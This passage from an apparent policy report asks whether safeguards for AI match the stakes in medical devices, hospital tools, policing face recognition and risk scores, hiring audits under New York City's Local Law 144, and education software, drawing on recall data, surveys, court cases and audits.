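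Implants are a clearer case of higher stakes, since replacing one may require surgery. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found six AI-enabled implants among 903 devices. The FDA cleared all six through 510(k), which shows that a high-stakes device can still take the least demanding of the three routes. Manufacturers later recalled two of the six, but that is too small a sample to estimate a recall rate.

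A better test would need a finer measure of stakes. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, cites a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum that grades software by the clinical situation and how much its output matters to the decision. Software that tells an emergency team to treat a stroke would rank above software that adds a measurement to a routine checkup. Researchers could grade a sample of the FDA's list this way and check whether software with higher grades has better trials.

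### Recalls

Recalls offer some evidence about whether testing works. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events.

The risk of a recall was highest in the first year after authorization. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five, so the risk fell to about 1.6 percentage points a year in the second and third years and less than 0.9 a year after that. Better testing before sale might have caught some of the early problems. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the year of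 clearance and the medical specialty.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar gap among 903 devices:

| Clinical study in the FDA's records | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but most of the gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The 95% ranges were very wide, at 1.6% to 16.8% without a study and 1.2% to 12.7% with one.

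The uncertainty is partly because 43 recalls are very few for a model with more than 30 variables. The researchers used a method that shrinks weak associations toward zero, to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real effects.

Hardware probably explains part of the raw gap. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software and hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices. If a clinical study made no difference to recalls, and hardware were part of 60% of the devices without a study but only 10% of those with one, the recall rates would be about 8% and 3%, close to the real ones. These shares are invented, but they fit the total number of devices with hardware in the study. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may be why their adjusted gap stayed large.

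However, the adjustment may have removed some of the real effect, because Ren and colleagues also controlled for problems that users and makers reported after sale. If poor testing leads to misuse, and misuse leads to recalls, controlling for misuse hides part of the harm from poor testing. The recall studies are therefore consistent with a benefit from clinical testing, but they can't show how large it is.

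Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm from AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for flipped images and wrong doses, but also for a cracking probe handle and lubricating grease that caused marks on head scans. A device with no recalls may be safe, or nobody may have noticed its errors.

### Monitoring by the FDA

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter. MAUDE has no figures on how often people use each device, and the companies involved may be more diligent about reporting, so these two products aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

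The report form works better for a broken part than for a gradual loss of accuracy. Suppose software misses 10% of tumors, and the rate rises to 15% after a hospital buys a new scanner. Among 1,000 patients with tumors, it now misses 150 instead of 100. Each of the extra 50 looks like an ordinary miss, so nobody has a malfunction to report. The same problem arises if software works worse for one ethnic group. In both cases, only someone who compares results across many patients would notice.

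Many reports also lack the details needed to investigate. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on all devices. Babic and colleagues read the two reports filed as deaths and found that neither gave grounds for blaming the device.

Ren and colleagues checked whether European safety notices could fill the gaps in MAUDE. Of the 43 recalled devices, 14 had reports in MAUDE, and another seven appeared only in the European notices. The other 22, about half of the devices with problems serious enough for a recall, appeared in neither.

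### Checks by hospitals

Hospitals can compare a model's predictions with what happened to their own patients, which isn't possible with MAUDE. In an outside evaluation, a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) asked hospitals in a 2024 survey how many of their predictive models they had checked with local data (*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*).

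| Check on most or all predictive models | Share of hospitals that use such models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% |
| Bias | 53% |
| Performance after adoption | 53% |
| All three | 47% |
| None of the three | 33% |

These checks are becoming more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which used a somewhat different sample from the same survey, found that the share of hospitals checking for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share checking for bias from 45% to 57%. But hospitals also seem less sure who developed their models. The share that didn't know rose from 1% to 17%.

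The answers are self-reported, like the Veterans Affairs entries in the federal inventory, and they don't show whether the riskiest models get the most attention. For example, a hospital with five models for life-threatening conditions and 15 for scheduling would count as checking "most" of its models if it checked only the scheduling models, but not if it checked only the five for life-threatening conditions.

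Safeguards also seem to depend on a hospital's resources. Everson and colleagues note that in 2023, independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate their models than hospitals in larger systems. The same model could therefore be well monitored in one hospital and barely monitored in another, even though the danger to each patient is the same.

### AI outside device review

Whether the FDA reviews a product depends largely on its intended purpose. Software that looks for tumors is a medical device, but tools that write up a doctor's visit or draft a message to a patient often fall outside device review. Hospitals have adopted these tools quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI.

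| Use of AI | Share of hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Writing notes from recordings of visits | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' health or risks | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Writing messages to patients | 42% |
| Writing discharge summaries | 34% |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% |

The share of hospitals using generative AI built into electronic health records nearly doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The 77% figure isn't comparable to the 32% because the 2024 survey covered only these built-in tools. Both surveys count any hospital that uses a tool, even if only for a few patients.

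An error in a note can be as dangerous as a misread scan. Suppose a doctor says that a patient takes 15 milligrams of a drug, and the software writes 50. If the doctor signs the note without noticing, a colleague may later prescribe the wrong dose. Most errors in notes are probably far less serious, but a hospital may produce many more notes than scans, so the total harm could still be large. The main safeguard is the doctor's reading of the note, but people often accept AI output they should reject. If the software isn't legally a medical device, device law doesn't require its maker to test it or report injuries.

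Some hospitals adopted generative AI without consistently checking the AI they already had. Figures from Everson and colleagues imply that among hospitals using both generative AI and predictive models in 2024, about 23% did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models. The survey didn't cover how these hospitals checked generative AI, which may need different methods. But a hospital without the staff to evaluate a risk score will probably struggle to evaluate thousands of AI-generated notes.

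Chatbots that advise patients can come closer to diagnosing them. *Symptom checkers*, a review of tools that suggest what might be wrong and whether to seek care, concludes that the evidence on their accuracy is still inadequate. The tools tend to be cautious, which protects people with serious illnesses but sends others to a doctor unnecessarily.

Regulators can review language models as medical devices. In 2025, Prof. Valmed, which answers clinical questions from a database of guidelines and research, became the first one approved in Europe as a class IIb device, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. A general chatbot might answer the same questions without that review if its maker doesn't present it as a medical product. Safeguards then depend more on the product's stated purpose than on the harm a wrong answer could do.

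### Redress

Patients harmed by AI can use the same channels as other patients. They can complain to the hospital, the board that licenses the doctor or the FDA. A complaint may lead to a correction or an investigation, but patients generally have to sue to get compensation.

In a malpractice case, a patient usually has to show that the care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the harm. A missed cancer alone doesn't prove either point. Even with AI, screening in the Swedish trial missed about one in five cancers. The patient would have to show that a competent radiologist would have caught the cancer and that earlier treatment would have helped. Good trials can make such cases easier to judge because they show how often careful screening still misses cancers.

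AI adds two difficulties. The patient may not know that software played a part, and it may be unclear whom to blame. *From promise to practice*, a review of AI in abdominal radiology, notes that the law doesn't make clear whether the developer, the hospital or the radiologist is liable for a wrong AI diagnosis. The hospital might blame the software, and the developer might respond that a doctor made the final decision. Babic and colleagues write that the details missing from MAUDE reports make it harder to establish who was responsible.

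A patient who spots a wrong dose in a note can ask the hospital to correct it before anyone acts on it, but if a patient dies from a missed cancer, a lawsuit can only compensate the family. Researchers could measure how well redress works by taking a random sample of confirmed AI errors and checking how many of the patients learned of the error, complained or sued, and received a correction or compensation.

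## How well do safeguards match the stakes in policing, courts and prisons?

Most of the evidence on AI in criminal justice concerns face recognition, which helps police identify suspects, and risk scores, which help judges and prison officials estimate how likely someone is to miss court or commit another crime. Errors in either can deprive innocent people of their liberty. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the United States.

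### From a photo to an arrest

Police usually start with a probe image, such as a still from a security camera. Software compares the face with a database of mugshots or driver's license photos and returns people who look similar. An analyst may pick out one of them, a detective investigates, a witness may view a photo lineup, and a judge may issue a warrant. Police or the judge could catch a wrong match at any of these steps. The failures below come from the local news outlet BridgeDetroit and from two ACLU lawyers, Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*.

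| Step | Possible safeguard | A known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | Allow searches only for serious crimes | Detroit police used the software for nearly two years without a policy |
| Running the search | Require training and keep a log | Someone on an email list of investigators ran the search that named Kimberlee Williams |
| Comparing the faces | Have a second trained examiner check | Maryland detectives relied on their own impression that Williams looked like the suspect |
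| Investigating | Look for evidence against the match | New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the suspect |
| Holding a lineup | Require other evidence first | A Detroit store employee who hadn't seen the theft picked out Robert Williams |
| Requesting a warrant | Tell the judge about the search | Maryland police allegedly concealed the search from the court |

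A lineup held after a face recognition search mostly repeats the same test, so it provides little independent confirmation. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. A search of ten million photos would then return about ten innocent people, all of whom look very much like the suspect. If police put one of them in a lineup with five people who look less like the suspect, the witness will probably choose that person. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind.

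Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance is much more useful. Kimberlee Williams's social media posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the Maryland bank fraud. In the case against Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, police didn't wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

### Known wrongful arrests

The ACLU lists 14 wrongful arrests from February 2019 to August 2025 but omits at least two reported cases, which would bring the total to at least 16. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days in 2024 over alleged check fraud, according to the AI Incident Database. Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested in Kentucky the same year, is suing a detective who allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

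The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives a different count, at least nine by March 2026, and describes the errors as "as much human as machine." All of these counts are minimums.

Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match are Black, and biased software is one possible reason. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, most algorithms have shown bias in tests by the US standards agency NIST, though the best ones now show very small differences between groups. Better software would not remove the disparity if police searched for Black suspects more often. All nine of Detroit's facial recognition searches in 2025 were for Black males.

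### How many searches police run

The rate of wrongful arrests is unknown because there is no national count of searches. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be one per 1,000 searches if police had run 16,000, but one per 100,000 if they had run 1.6 million.

Detroit publishes unusually good figures. Its police ran 115 searches in 2020, about 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Three people are known to have been wrongly arrested there, and one of them, Robert Williams, won a settlement in 2024 that tightened the rules. The ACLU of Michigan lists the main terms:

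- Police may not arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup.
- They may not hold a lineup without independent evidence against the person.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get a warrant.
- A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The new rules, which took effect in August 2024, can't fully explain the fall in searches, although the department credits them for it. At the 2023 pace, police would have run about 58 searches by the end of July 2024, but they ran only 28 in the entire year, so the decline must have started before the rules took effect.

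It is also too early to say whether each search has become safer. Even if one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would have about a 69% chance of producing none. But running fewer searches puts fewer people at risk, which may be the settlement's main benefit.

Detroit does a better job of monitoring whether officers follow its facial recognition rules than of monitoring harm. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists no searches that broke department policy from January to April 12, 2026. But the department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. It had completed the audit of old warrants by March 2026 but could not immediately provide a summary.

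### Training and policy

Federal agencies had not yet required any training when their agents ran the roughly 60,000 searches mentioned earlier, according to GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023). At the FBI, only ten of the 196 employees with access to one service had completed facial recognition training.

Some of this has improved. The FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023, and agencies have carried out seven of GAO's ten recommendations. The other three, all about privacy requirements, were still open when GAO last updated their status in 2026.

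Local rules vary widely. According to BridgeDetroit, at least 15 states restrict or regulate police face recognition. Yu and Wessler count more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions that ban it, and note that Indiana has a law similar to Detroit's limit on warrants. Many departments also have policies that treat a match only as a lead. A Washington Post investigation from January 2025, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested people without independent evidence, in most cases against their department's policy, and that one police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match."

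Courts are beginning to enforce the distinction between a lead and proof. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." According to the complaint, the Florence Police Department's policy already prohibited identifying a suspect by face recognition alone. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial. In another lawsuit, Reno's liability depends on how the city trained its officers, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026).

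### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents use face recognition differently. In May 2025, ICE began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets an agent photograph someone's face or fingerprints and get possible matches on the spot. There is no lineup, and the agent may act on the result before a judge or lawyer is involved.

The DHS face-scanning app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If it compared a face with all of them and wrongly matched one in a million, each scan would produce about 1,200 false matches. Searching fewer photos or requiring a closer resemblance can reduce that number, but requiring a closer resemblance also misses more true matches.

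An official testified that the app gave two different names for the same detained woman, both wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. One case can't show how often such errors happen, and the app's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* gives neither the number of scans nor an error rate.

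That entry, from January 2026, classifies ICE's use as high-impact and lists every safeguard as in progress: testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, a fail-safe and appeals. By then, agents had been using the app for eight months. ICE did not test the matching models itself because Customs and Border Protection operates them, and ICE's entry doesn't show whether that agency tested them. But FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE had not identified the app's potential impacts.

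DHS filled in most of the safeguard answers for its high-impact systems in July, three months after OMB's deadline, but those answers don't show whether the safeguards were in place during those three months.

Redress seems especially weak. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, cites a DHS document under which people can't opt out and the government keeps their data for 15 years, even if they are US citizens. According to a report described in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, people may not know that agents used the app and may have no clear way to challenge its result. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet* reports that Illinois has sued the department, accusing it of rolling back internal safeguards, including a 2023 directive on face recognition.

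A court can still review the arrest itself. In February 2026 a judge ruled that ICE's arrests of farm workers in Oregon were unlawful because agents had no warrant, according to Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Agents had scanned at least one worker's face with a facial recognition app, but the judge did not rule on the app's accuracy.

More agencies may soon have similar tools. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give possibly more than 1,000 agencies access to a face recognition app that checks immigration status.

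### What a validation study measures

Risk-scoring tools turn facts such as age, earlier convictions and missed court dates into a number. Many are simple point systems that some definitions of AI exclude. The Public Safety Assessment, which many US courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors under a published formula. The formula for COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts and prisons use, is secret.

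A validation study compares the scores with what people later did. It usually reports two things:

- **Ranking:** take one person who was rearrested and one who wasn't. How often did the first have the higher score? Guessing would give 50%, and tools in use often reach about 65% to 70%.
- **Calibration:** did people with a given score get rearrested as often as the tool predicted?

Local validation matters because a tool can lose its calibration when it moves to a new place, even if it still ranks people correctly by risk. Suppose 30% of people with the highest score missed court where researchers developed the tool. If another county sends text reminders, perhaps only 18% will miss court there. The score may still identify who is most likely to miss court, but judges who rely on the old figure will overestimate the risk and may jail too many people.

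Such studies leave out people who stayed in jail. They also usually count arrests instead of crimes, so a neighborhood with more police can look more dangerous than it is.

Fairness adds another difficulty. In 2016 ProPublica studied COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants but only 24% of white defendants as higher-risk. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both can be true, as these invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people show:

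| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rearrested, of those rated high-risk | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Rearrested, of those rated low-risk | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Not rearrested in total | 600 | 720 |
| Rated high-risk, of those not rearrested | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

Each rating corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are three times as likely as those in the other group to have been rated high-risk, because rearrests are more common in group A. A validation study that reports only calibration would not show this gap.

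### How often anyone repeats the check

Some laws set a schedule for revalidating risk assessment tools. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to revalidate the federal prison system's tool, PATTERN, every year. A 2019 California law requires agencies to revalidate pretrial tools at least every three years. But there seems to be no national record of which local courts check their tools, so researchers would have to ask each court.

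Courts have sometimes used a tool before anyone validated it locally. When Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS in 2016, judges were already seeing its scores at sentencing, but nobody had completed a validation for the state's population.

### What judges do with the scores

An accurate score affects liberty only if judges respond to it. The main field studies are now several years old:

- **Kentucky:** a 2011 law made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.
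- **Virginia:** Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Neither imprisonment nor reoffending detectably fell overall. Judges often showed leniency to young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky because of their age.
- **Wisconsin:** in a trial in Dane County, researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

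These judges did not simply follow the software, unlike many of the people in the experiments on human oversight described earlier. This limits the harm a bad score can do, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions, since judges can also override good scores and lose their benefit.

### What defendants can find out

In *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis had received six years in prison after a judge considered COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its formula secret. The court rejected the appeal, partly because he could check the facts that went into the scores and partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It did set limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and reports to judges must warn them that:

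- the formula is secret
- nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin
- studies had raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders
- its developers had not designed it for sentencing.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The warnings cost little and are easy to enforce, but they give judges little idea of how much to discount a score. Checking the inputs also can't reveal a badly chosen weight. If a formula gave too many points for a first arrest at a young age, a defendant could confirm the age and still receive a misleading score.

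Loomis knew about the scores, but defendants often don't learn that police used face recognition, according to the Washington Post's findings in the AI Incident Database. Police may write in a report only that investigators identified the suspect. New Jersey requires police to notify defendants. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defense details about the search and the software.

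A British court went further and considered whether the police themselves knew enough about their software. In *Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against the force's use of live face recognition, which scans passersby for people on a watchlist. The rules left officers too much discretion over where to use it and whom to look for. The force had also never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the court did not find that it was. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential. The court held that this did not excuse the force from its legal duty to check for bias, whereas in Wisconsin a company's secrecy had led to a warning.

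### Do courts already provide enough review?

Criminal courts have safeguards that few patients or job applicants have. A judge has to approve a warrant, defendants have a right to a lawyer, and prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Kimberlee Williams, Vernau and Osorio, so one could argue that the system eventually caught the errors in their cases and that AI-specific safeguards would add little.

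But these protections depend on judges and defense lawyers knowing that a suspect's name came from a face search. Otherwise, judges can't ask how reliable the search was, and defense lawyers can't challenge the match. The judge in Osorio's case saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had explained how he identified his suspect.

Corrections also come late. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail before the last charges were dropped. Most US convictions come from guilty pleas, so the evidence is often never tested at trial. Research by Will Dobbie and others has found that detention before trial makes people more likely to plead guilty. An innocent person who takes a plea deal to get home may never appear on a list of wrongful arrests, so the known cases probably overstate how well courts correct these errors.

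Compensation comes even later, if at all. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. The city settled in 2024, paying $300,000 according to the AI Incident Database. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman arrested in 2025 over a crime in North Dakota, is suing for $10 million, as TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports. Victims who sue an officer often have to overcome qualified immunity, which protects officials who did not violate clearly established law. Victims who never learn that police used a face search may not realize they have a case.

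### Safeguards against lost liberty

Kimberlee Williams's six months in jail would be comparable in harm to several aggravated assaults, based on the median answers in Stevenson and Mayson's survey. The next table shows the evidence on safeguards against harms this severe.

| Evidence | Local face recognition | Mobile Fortify | Risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Depends on the state or city | OMB's seven minimum practices | Regular validation under some laws; warnings in Wisconsin |
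| Reported | Many policies allow matches only as leads | All in progress in January 2026 | Developers and agencies publish some validations |
| Performed | Officers in several cases skipped the required checks | No published test results or error rate | Some local validations; no national count |
| Effective | Searches fell in Detroit, but the effect per search is unknown | Unknown | Small, fading or mixed effects on judges' decisions |

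In face recognition, the strongest safeguards do not appear to be where the stakes are highest. Detroit has some of the strictest rules in the country, but its police used face recognition only nine times in 2025. The Mobile Fortify app is available to immigration agents across the country, and a wrong match can contribute to detention or deportation. Yet it was in use for at least eight months before ICE reported any completed safeguard. Ten scans a year would be enough to exceed Detroit's use, though the size of the mismatch depends on the exact number.

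## How well do safeguards match the stakes in hiring and education?

Hiring and education belong together because a mistake in either usually does moderate harm to one person, but a single piece of software may assess millions of people, most of whom never learn how it affected the decision. The EU's high-risk rules for such software do not apply until December 2027. New York City already has a law on hiring software, and researchers and government auditors have studied how well the law works.

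### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has barred employers in the city from using software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless it has been audited for bias within the past year. The audit must be an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor." Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The notice must explain how to ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

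The core of the audit is the impact ratio. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, tells auditors to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Real figures come from Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, who obtained records of 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games and used the results to recommend some of them to employers. It recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so

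impact ratio = 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90.

US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign if the gap is too large to be due to chance. Pymetrics passes by that standard. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

A good overall ratio can hide large gaps in individual jobs, as these invented figures show:

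| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 for Black applicants |
| Clerk | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.77 for white applicants |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. If the software had recommended Black applicants there as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. The city's guidance seems to let auditors pool different jobs and employers, so an audit could miss these disparities.

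A low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer can argue that the test measures what the job requires. The researchers had no data on whether it did. But pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before use, which suggests that a vendor's own testing isn't enough.

The audits have other gaps. They must cover race and sex but don't have to cover age or disability. Auditors aren't allowed to infer an applicant's race, so people who don't state it are left out of that part of the analysis. In the pymetrics data, that was about 60% of applicants. Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't say how to test for statistical significance, or whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, also stresses that this last choice matters. Software could recommend men and women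 equally often while recruiters still interview mostly men.

### Who complies, and who checks

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The 373 employers for which they found no audit didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have posted an audit the students missed or still have been looking for an auditor.

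Employers can also decide that the law doesn't cover them. It applies only if they rely solely on the software's output, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule another conclusion. So two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

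Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been that fair, but employers with worse results have a good reason not to publish them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one violation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

The city has powers that the students lacked, but it rarely used them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective." The department had received only two complaints, according to Hoodline (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

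The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the independence of the companies' auditors and the data those auditors used. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the 32 came from lists of companies that had already published audits. The sample therefore included only companies that had at least tried to comply, and left out those that had published nothing.

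Vilda Vera Mayuga, the department's commissioner at the time, testified that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). After the state audit, the department fully accepted 10 of 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to research why complaints were so rare.

Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. A May 2026 bill would create an AI oversight office with an online complaint portal, and a New York City Council law requires a study of how these tools affect employees. More inspectors could catch more bad audits, but employers would still decide whether they need an audit.

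### *Mobley v. Workday* and repeated rejection

Local Law 144 doesn't give applicants a right to sue, so they mostly have to rely on general discrimination law. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether discrimination law also applies to software vendors. In July 2024 the judge allowed claims against Workday as an "agent" of the employers that use its software. Claims against vendors matter because a case against one employer would cover only a small part of what a widely used tool does.

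In 2025 the court allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action for people aged 40 and over. They have to opt in, and Workday can later ask the court to break up the group. The case remains undecided more than three years after Derek Mobley first sued in February 2023, so any compensation would come long after applicants needed the job. New York's audits don't have to test for age bias.

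The pymetrics data show that one vendor's software repeatedly rejected some applicants, but they aren't evidence about Workday. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, about 3% would have received none. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and also found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days.

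Applying more widely helps. In a simulation, each of 939 applicants passed at least 52 of the vendor's 495 models. But applicants seeking jobs related to their earlier ones would need about 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. The researchers didn't know how qualified the applicants were, so some of the repeated rejections may have been justified. Discrimination law would help wrongly rejected applicants only if the software rejected them because of a protected trait, such as race or age.

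Federal help is also shrinking. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, criticizes the Trump administration for attacking disparate-impact rules. Those rules cover practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate, which is the usual problem with hiring software. The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states maintain in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that the rules remain enforceable, and the president can't repeal a law by executive order. But applicants may increasingly depend on states and private lawsuits.

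Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether an applicant's AI score counts as a consumer report, like a credit report (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). If so, applicants could have a right to see the report and dispute mistakes.

### Grading, exam monitoring and AI detectors

Researchers have measured error rates for several education tools, though often only after schools had started using them.

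**Grading.** Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing company ETS had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, grade more than 13,000 student essays. Its scores averaged 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 from human graders. The gap was slightly larger for Asian American students, at 1.1 points. The model had seen no graded examples, whereas companies that grade state exams normally train their software on essays people have scored.

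Massachusetts uses software to score student essays. In 2025, about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays, or 0.2%, received wrong scores, NBC10 Boston reported. People also score 10% of the essays as a check, which should have included about 140 of the wrong ones. But it was a teacher in Lowell, rereading third-graders' essays, who noticed the problem. The state had all the affected essays rescored.

**Exam monitoring.** In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, 30 students took an exam while the program Proctorio monitored them. Six of them cheated, as the researchers had instructed, and the software flagged none of the six. Because so few students cheated, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 40%. False alarms may also affect some groups of students more than others. A 2022 study of 357 US students by Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues found that a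 different program flagged students with darker skin more often.

Schools are supposed to review the exam sessions that AI monitoring flags, but many don't. When ProctorU stopped selling AI-only monitoring in 2021, it said schools had reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions.

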